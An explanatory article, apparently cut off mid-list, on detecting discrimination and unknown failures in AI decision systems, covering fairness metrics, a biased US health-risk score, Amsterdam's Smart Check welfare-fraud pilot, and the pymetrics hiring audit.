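# How unknown failures and discriminatory outcomes of AI systems are discovered, and who should look for them

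## How discrimination is measured and why tests before release miss some failures

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or inform decisions about people. Employers use them to rank job applicants, welfare offices to choose claims to investigate, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and banks to set loan terms. Most of these systems are predictive models. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, collects records of past cases, fits a statistical model that links the facts in each record to a later outcome, and applies the model to new people. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, is often not the developer. A developer that sells its system to others is a vendor.

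An AI system can do well on average and still treat some people worse than others. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes an early case from a British medical school in the 1980s. The school had more applicants than places, so it developed a program to sort applications, using past admission files as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done the same. Anyone who had tested the program against those decisions would have found it accurate.

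A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong, unlike a single error such as misreading one CV. For example, a recruiting algorithm at Amazon marked down applications from women's colleges, according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026). An unknown failure is a failure mode that nobody responsible for the system has listed or tested for, though the people it affects may know about it.

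The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, such as sex, race, age or disability. Under the US theory of disparate impact, a practice that mentions no protected trait can be unlawful because of its unequal effects; European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A measured disparity does not decide such a case by itself, since the employer can defend the practice. Some unfair treatment fits neither kind. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that an AI system may sort people into new classes that correlate with no protected trait, and that most discrimination statutes then do not apply, even if the sorting deepens social inequality.

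### Comparing selection rates

The simplest measure needs two facts about each person: the group they belong to and the decision they received. For each group,

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The ratio takes no account of how many people stand behind it, and in a small group one or two decisions can push it across the line. Testers therefore add a significance test, commonly the pooled two-sample z-test:

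z = (p_A − p_B) ÷ √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pooled rate, which is everyone selected divided by everyone who applied. The test assumes that both groups have the same underlying chance of selection. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that luck alone would produce under that assumption, and z is the observed gap measured in standard errors. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is statistically significant, because luck would produce a value that extreme in only about 5% of samples. A disparity that is both large (a ratio below 0.8) and statistically significant is adverse impact.

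Suppose an employer selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 14 of 40 from group B. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the impact ratio is 0.70. The pooled rate is 114 ÷ 240, or 0.475, which gives a standard error of about 0.087 and a z of about 1.7. A tester who requires both a low impact ratio and a statistically significant difference would not flag this result. If group B instead had 100 applicants, with 35 selected, the ratio would still be 0.70, but z would be about 2.5 and the tester would flag it.

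| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 14 of 40 | 0.70 | 1.73 | No |
| 100 of 200 | 21 of 60 | 0.70 | 2.04 | Yes |
| 100 of 200 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.46 | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 | No |

Group B is treated the same in the first three rows, which differ only in the amount of evidence. In the first row, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 31 percentage points, so the data can't rule out either equal treatment or a very large disparity. In the last row, the gap of two points is statistically significant but too small to violate the four-fifths rule. Because minority groups are smaller, a significance test is least able to detect discrimination against the people it is most often meant to protect.

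### Comparing errors

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. Error rates do, but calculating them also requires each person's true outcome, such as whether the applicant could do the job. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the system selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it selects. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, a 2026 article, gives the standard names for the fairness criteria based on these rates: demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

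These standards can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 25 in group B can do the job. A tool that picks exactly the qualified people makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds, but its impact ratio is 0.5. A tool that picks the best 50 from each group has an impact ratio of 1, but it selects 25 of the 75 unqualified applicants in group B and none in group A. A claim that a system "passed a fairness test" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rates the tester compared. Employers also never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, a gap researchers call selective labels, so the error rates that matter most are often impossible to compute.

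When a system produces scores, evaluators can also check whether the scores are calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome regardless of group.

### What a test before release leaves out

The usual test in machine learning is to set aside part of the collected data, fit the model on the rest, and count how often the model is right on the part set aside. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) objects that this measures how well the training worked on one source of data and guarantees nothing about how the model will behave in use. The people in the two parts resemble each other because they come from the same collected data, but people at another hospital or employer may be different.

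*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers examined it across 38,455 hospitalisations, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised this because, as the review explains, they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a pattern across a whole population. This case concerns accuracy in general, but the same reasoning applies even more strongly to disparities, which can only be seen by comparing groups, while a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection.

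Deployers could test AI systems on their own populations, but many do not. A study reported by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health found that about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The study also found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them. The figures come from a 2023 survey, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, so current practice may differ.

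Even when a test covers the right population, an average can hide a failure. Rostamzadeh and colleagues criticise the standard test for giving every example and every kind of mistake equal weight. If a group makes up 2% of the test data, a model can be wrong about half of its members and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate harmless mistakes from serious ones, which they illustrate by contrasting a vision system that mistakes a cat for a dog with one that mistakes a person for an animal. They recommend borrowing from software engineering, where testers write separate cases for situations in which errors would be serious, though this only helps with the cases someone thinks to write.

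Testers can report results for each group instead of an average over everyone, but the number of groups becomes a problem as they add traits. A group's description can set each yes/no trait to yes or no, or leave it open, so k traits give 3^k descriptions. One of these leaves every trait open and describes everybody, which leaves 3^k − 1 possible subgroups. Two traits give 8, and ten give 59,048.

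Checking one trait at a time can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of four groups and selects 60 younger women, 40 older women, 40 younger men and 60 older men. Women and men are both selected at a rate of 50%, as are younger and older applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 1 for both sex and age. But older women are selected at two-thirds the rate of older men, a statistically significant difference (z = 2.8).

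Checking every group runs into the sample-size problem again. Ten yes/no traits define 1,024 groups in which every trait is fixed, so 10,000 applicants spread evenly would leave about ten people in each. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 59,048 comparisons would also produce roughly 2,950 false alarms for a system that treated everyone alike. Stricter thresholds remove most of those, but they also miss some real disparities. In practice, someone chooses a short list of groups to check, and failures outside the list stay unknown.

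**Demographic data are missing.** All of these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group, and the records are often blank or late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 5 million patients of over 1,000 US primary care practices, using records that timestamped every update. The timestamps showed when a practice first reported each patient's race, and whether it did so only after repeated visits. Delays were common, and their frequency varied by race. The researchers then worked out what disparity checks would have shown with only the data available at the time. The results were most distorted for states and single practices. For single practices, it was not unusual for estimates of how common a health outcome was to be off by ten percentage points or more.

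A common workaround is to estimate race from a person's first name, surname and address. Gosciak and colleagues found such estimates relatively accurate for individuals but of limited help in correcting the disparity figures. This matters for testing because an auditor who waits for complete records gets a better answer only after the decisions have taken effect.

Gaps elsewhere in the record can make the model itself less accurate for one group. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review, cites a study of asthma prediction in which the error rate for the poorest quarter of children was 1.35 times that of better-off children, partly because 41% of the poorer children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the others.

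**Proxies can reveal protected traits.** Developers sometimes delete race or sex from the data to prevent discrimination, but this leaves proxies in place, which are inputs that carry information about a protected trait without naming it. Suppose two districts each supply 100 applicants. Group B makes up 80 of them in the first district and 20 in the second, and the rest belong to group A. A tool with no data on group membership selects 40% of each group in the first district and 60% of each group in the second. It therefore selects 44 of the 100 applicants in group B and 56 of the 100 in group A, an impact ratio of 0.79.

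Some proxies are harder to guess than an address. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, published in 2022, mentions a stroke-risk model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify patients who use a lot of health care, so a model built on them can perform differently for people who seldom see a doctor. Deleting the protected trait can also make testing harder, because the tester needs it to compute any of the rates above.

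### A health-risk score that predicted the wrong thing

A test compares predictions with a recorded outcome, which machine-learning researchers call the label. The label is often only a stand-in for what the deployer wants to know, so a model can pass every test against it and still fail at its purpose. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage however well they do the job. Coston describes a welfare case in the United Kingdom, where the Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect fraud, which requires intent. Its label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so it also covered honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with characteristics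 including age and disability.

The best-documented example is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex needs attention from dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of them at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label the developer had trained it on, and the patients' later health records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for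 consideration.

The researchers compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Measures of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its bias came from its label, each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Judged against cost, the score looked fair. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the costs were about as close near the top. But the health system spent on average $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues cite barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health care system,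 and doctors' differing treatment of Black patients as possible reasons. Because of this spending gap, a model that predicts cost accurately must understate the needs of Black patients, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure is hypothetical because it assumes no health gap at a given score, and no retrained model achieved it. In a separate experiment, they trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was cost and 26.7% Black when it was active chronic conditions. The health-based model lost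 only a modest amount of conventional accuracy, since the patients it ranked highest still accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost-based model.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of this disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of the score. At least in this case, human review of a flawed score was a much weaker remedy than a better label.

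Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two sides then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer could evidently have found the problem earlier with data it already held, but it had tested how well the score predicted cost, which was also how the industry's actuaries compared such products.

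Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the synthetic version of the hospital data released by the 2019 team to study what a developer could do if cost were the only label available. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 inputs and the other on the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients. This contradicts the common advice to give a model all available data. The paper proves that including an input does harm when, other inputs being equal, a change in that input is associated with a rise in the label and a fall in the true outcome, or the reverse. Checking this condition requires some knowledge of the true outcome,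 or an assumption about it.

Detecting bias may also take less data than the original study had. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method, AEquity, that identified the least biased label in the health-cost example using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

Coston offers a more general check, a statistical test of whether a model predicts something it should not. The tester names an outcome that is off limits as a target, such as race, and one or more acceptable labels. The test then measures the model's average prediction error, or loss, on each, after adjusting the scores to each outcome separately so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not decide the result. The model passes only if

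expected loss on the forbidden outcome > expected loss on every acceptable label

The procedure assumes that the model fails unless there is strong evidence otherwise. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Not passing is inconclusive, as Coston notes, but it gives the developer reason to reconsider whether the prediction task makes sense. The test would suit a case like the medical school's, but it is less useful against a failure that nobody suspects, because someone has to specify the forbidden outcome first.

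Routine checking has lagged behind these methods. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* noted in 2024, five years after the health-score study, that there was still no agreed quantitative method for regularly checking deployed health models for bias.

### Systems that change and answers that vary

A test before release describes one version of a system and one set of people at one time. Applicants change, and so do the decisions that produce new data. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and average levels of crime. They record more crime there than elsewhere, and a model trained on those records will direct them back to it. The system can also change without any action by the deployer. While Google researchers were preparing a benchmark in 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used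 to select its questions, went out of service, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. A deployer in the same position would have test results for the old model while using the new one.

That benchmark illustrates a further limit, which affects language models in particular: the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, order or layout but not the logic. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

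The usual score is the share of tries that are correct. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter score, the chance that four tries drawn from a model's six tries at a question are all correct. If the model gets c of the six right, this is the number of ways to choose four from c divided by 15, the number of ways to choose four from six. A model that gets five of the six right scores 83% on the usual score and 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, on the strict one. Multiplying the strict scores of the four questions in a family gives the chance that all sixteen tries are correct.

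The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeats and variants, they averaged 86%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. Small gaps between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, trailed Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

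The benchmark contains no test of discrimination and includes only questions that some model had already failed, so its percentages are not direct evidence about hiring or welfare. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The point about sampling still applies to tests for discrimination. An auditor who gives a language model two CVs that differ only in the name, once each, sees only one of the answers the model might give to each. Either a difference or a match between the two answers may be due to chance. Repeating the test deals with that, but only for the wording the auditor chose.

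Wording mattered a good deal. Among the twelve best models, failures within a family were usually confined to one of its four questions. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions, which human reviewers had judged to follow the same logic, drew 11 wrong answers in 324 tries. A tester who had written only those three would have recorded an error rate of about 3%.

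## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, corrected before launch and biased in the pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model far more thoroughly than most deployers do. The model, called Smart Check, chose which welfare applications to investigate. Before launch, the city compared the model's errors across groups, found a disparity against people with a migration background and corrected it. In a 2023 pilot on live applications, the corrected model again showed disparities, mostly against the opposite groups.

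Outsiders can follow the case in detail because the city disclosed its code and documents as soon as reporters asked for them. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The reporters had to trust those totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

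### How the city built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm that profiled parents who claimed childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to avoid a repeat. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much in benefits must pay it back.

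Under the existing process, a case worker reads each application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check would replace the case worker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

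The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can serve as a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate effect for most inputs and adds the effects together, so staff can see how much each input contributed to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

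The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' own analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two weaknesses in this data. Staff had labelled each case as "investigation-worthy" or not, which the city admitted was partly a matter of interpretation, so the model could learn any prejudice in their judgements. The data also came only from people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas case workers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients.

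The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing staff did much of the work.

### What the first tests found

The city first had to decide which errors to compare. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the original model, which rank the two groups differently:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
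|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure, because flags against them were more often mistaken, and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. This measure is also practical, because the city can calculate it without knowing the truth about people it never investigated.

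Measuring wrongful flags as a share of all applicants made the disparity look smaller. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but the ratio was 1.7 among people who had done nothing to warrant investigation. The ratios differ because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants in this data were labelled as worth investigating (about 60%, compared with about 47% of Dutch applicants, calculated from the table).

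To see how the model would do on ordinary applications, the city ran it on those it had received between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff then re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, from May 2022, showed three disparities in wrongful flags:

- The model was about 30% more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly than Dutch ones.
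- It was almost twice as likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality wrongly as people with a Western one.
- It was 14% more likely to flag men wrongly than women.

The city also ran the same check on its case workers, which few deployers do. The case workers were biased too, but in the other direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports concluded that, overall, the model treated vulnerable groups worse than the case workers did.

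### Correcting the model by reweighting

The city corrected the disparity by nationality with a method called reweighting. The developers changed neither the inputs nor the labels. They made some past cases count for more than others during training, so that in the weighted data a positive label was no more common in one group than in the other. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

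weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) ÷ share of cases with both

Suppose the data contain 100 past cases from Western applicants and 100 from non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases as worth investigating. Half of all cases have the label, so if it were unrelated to nationality, 50 cases in each group would have it.

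| Past cases | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |

The 40 positive Western cases now count as 50, and so do the 60 positive non-Western ones. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to give high scores for inputs that are common among non-Western applicants. As in this example, Amsterdam's weights made positive Western cases count for more and positive non-Western cases count for less.

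The correction worked on the groups it targeted. When the city repeated its test on the 2021–22 applications, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than case workers. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

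The reporters' later analysis found two drawbacks. First, the gap in the second measure, the share of flags that were mistaken, grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, because a sufficiently accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. But when the groups' true rates differ, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise both the third and fourth measures in the table. The third equals the fourth multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate, and that share differs between the groups.

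Reweighting by nationality also increased the model's bias against full-time parents, whom the original model was already more likely to flag wrongly than people without children. The city had not noticed, and a spokesperson said afterwards that its bias analysis "did not look at whether a benefit applicant had children or not". The city could have found this unknown failure without a live trial, because it already held the data.

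### The live pilot

The pilot ran for about three months in 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July. Unlike in the earlier test, a flag could lead to a real investigation. An enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second officer investigated those that did, and a third employee made the final decision on benefits.

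Accounts differ on how directly the city could compare the model with its case workers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' analysis, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two side by side. The officer's check may explain the discrepancy, but checking only flagged applications cannot show which others a case worker would have picked.

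This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. Both gaps had reversed since the first test of the original model and were now in the same direction as those in the case workers' own errors.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Case workers | Dutch | Women |
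| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2021–22 applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model did not save work either. The number of investigations rose, and according to Lighthouse Reports, investigations were about as likely to find something as under the old process. But the city reports in its project overview, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, that the model appeared to outperform the old method in a final evaluation, with fewer false positives. It also describes the bias analysis in that evaluation as inconclusive. The reporters' account of the model's performance is better supported, because they published the figures and code behind it.

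The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for detecting a disparity. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher. But z would be only about 1.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the same relative difference would be statistically significant. A pilot of this size could therefore give the city good reason to worry about a disparity without proving that one existed.

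Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, similarly said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, decided against this and told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. He later explained that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

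### Why the bias reversed

The published figures show that reweighting alone did not reverse the bias. The same reweighted model produced nearly equal results for nationality on the 2021–22 applications and unequal ones in 2023. The change for men and women is stronger evidence, because the city had not reweighted by sex and the corrected model was still more likely to flag men wrongly on the older applications. Something other than the weights must have differed between the two tests, whether the applicants, the staff who judged the flagged cases, or luck, but the figures are not enough to tell which.

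They do help explain why the model flagged too many people. The ratio of wrongful flags to missed cases was much higher in the pilot than before, which suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. As a rough calculation, if half the training cases were investigation-worthy, a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case from a similar population is too. If only 7% of new applications are investigation-worthy, and the two populations are otherwise alike, the same score means a chance of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily fix this problem, but sees no similarly simple fix for the reversed bias.

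In November 2026, Ionescu and colleagues released a study that helps show what reweighting does and doesn't do. They simulated 10,000 people at a time, divided into two groups with different rates of some event, such as an illness, and trained models to predict the event with and without reweighting. They repeated this 3,000 times under each of six conditions. Because they had generated the data, they knew every true outcome.

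Reweighting made the groups' results more similar, but partly by making the predictions worse for one of them. In one condition, the predicted event affected 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority. A standard statistical model missed 30.7% of the minority's true cases without reweighting and 36.8% with it, or about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of the group. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from this deterioration. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the deterioration.

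Small groups are affected most because reweighting pulls each group's rate towards the overall average, and a large group largely determines that average. Suppose the earlier example had 400 Western cases, still with 40% positive labels, and 100 non-Western cases with 60%. The overall rate is then 44%. Reweighting raises the Western rate by only 4 points and lowers the non-Western rate by 16. For the type of model that Ionescu and colleagues studied most closely, a logistic regression that includes group membership, they give the size of the shift in each group's predictions as

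shift = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] − ln[p_g ÷ (1 − p_g)]

where p is the overall rate and p_g is the group's own rate. The shift is negative for a group with an above-average rate, whose members then get lower scores, and positive for a group with a below-average rate.

This account fits the first half of what happened in Amsterdam. Non-Dutch applicants had the higher rate of positive labels, and reweighting moved wrongful flags away from people with a migration background, relative to everyone else. But the harm is different. Ionescu and colleagues worry about missed cases because a missed illness goes untreated, whereas an applicant whom Smart Check missed avoided an investigation. In Amsterdam, reweighting would harm the group with the lower rate of positive labels, because the model then flags more of its members.

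The account does not explain why equal results became unequal in the pilot. Ionescu and colleagues always tested their models on people from the same simulated population as the training data, so they did not test a change like Amsterdam's move from old applications to new ones. Reweighting did overshoot in one of their tests, in which a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes/no questions, went from almost no gap between the groups to a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. But that gap appeared immediately, and Amsterdam's test before the pilot showed no overshoot.

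The comparison is inexact for other reasons too. The simulated models had data on each person's group and learned from accurate labels, while Smart Check had no data on nationality and learned from labels that depended partly on judgement. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effect may differ when a model picks up differences between groups through proxies rather than group membership.

The correction made before launch may have caused the pilot's bias against Dutch applicants. The developers set the weights to cancel a difference in the old investigations. If that difference was smaller among the 2023 applicants, the same weights would have corrected too much and shifted wrongful flags onto Dutch applicants. This conjecture would not explain the reversal between men and women, and testing it would require the true rates for each group in 2023, including among people the model did not flag.

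### Whether the city should have tried it on people

City officials could reasonably regard the pilot as a success of a kind, because it revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed and ended after a few months, before the model came into routine use. De Koning said the city wanted to see whether the model would work, and did not assume that it must. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. If that is right, some failures will stay unknown until a deployer uses the system.

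The people the model would judge had asked the city not to run the experiment. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. Its feedback led the city to use fewer inputs and to leave out age. But in March 2022, two months before the first bias results, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city calls the council's input "valuable" and notes that it later discontinued the algorithm, but does not mention that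 the council had asked it to stop.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned officials in a letter that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fairness to subgroups such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The finding about parents supports this worry, because parents were not among the groups the city had checked. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, a moral question that testing could not settle. In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project.

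The officials make a stronger case for testing the model on new data than for letting the test affect applicants. The reversal appeared only in applications from 2023, so more analysis of the old ones might never have revealed it. But the city had already shown with the 2021–22 applications that staff could check the model's flags without affecting applicants. It could have done the same with newer applications while case workers went on deciding whom to investigate. That would have taken staff time and revealed less about how officials use the scores, but nobody would have been investigated because of an unproven model.

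Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants public bodies to stop using them now, before any ban takes effect (Van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited algorithms for government ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as sex. Bodaar, who had worked on the project, said of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore."

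Stopping the model did not end the discrimination, because Amsterdam went back to its case workers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the human process was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms apply equally to that process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminates and said the council had always maintained this. The city promised a report on bias among its case workers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

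## The pymetrics hiring tool, which passed an audit in 2020 and showed adverse impact in 2026

Amsterdam had one model to test, but a hiring vendor may have hundreds, each built for a different job. Outsiders can therefore approve the vendor's testing process, or its combined results, even though the model for a particular job treats one group badly.

pymetrics, a US company founded in 2013, sold employers a screening tool based on online games and promised to check every model for disparities by race and sex before release. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, confirmed in 2020 that the company's software carried out this check as described. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, later examined about 4.2 million recommendations that the company's models had made to employers. They found adverse impact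 against Black applicants at about one in ten of the positions they could test.

### How the tool works

Job applicants at pymetrics's clients play at least twelve short games, which have no winners or losers and are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and altruism. The software records how each person plays as a set of numbers (64 in the version that Wilson's team examined). The model receives those numbers but not the person's name, race, sex or age.

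The company trains a separate model for each role a client wants to fill. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the three sets of players behind each model:

- The "in group" is usually 50 to 100 of the client's current employees in the role, chosen because they perform well.
- The "out group" is a sample of earlier players from the company's database, who stand in for likely applicants.
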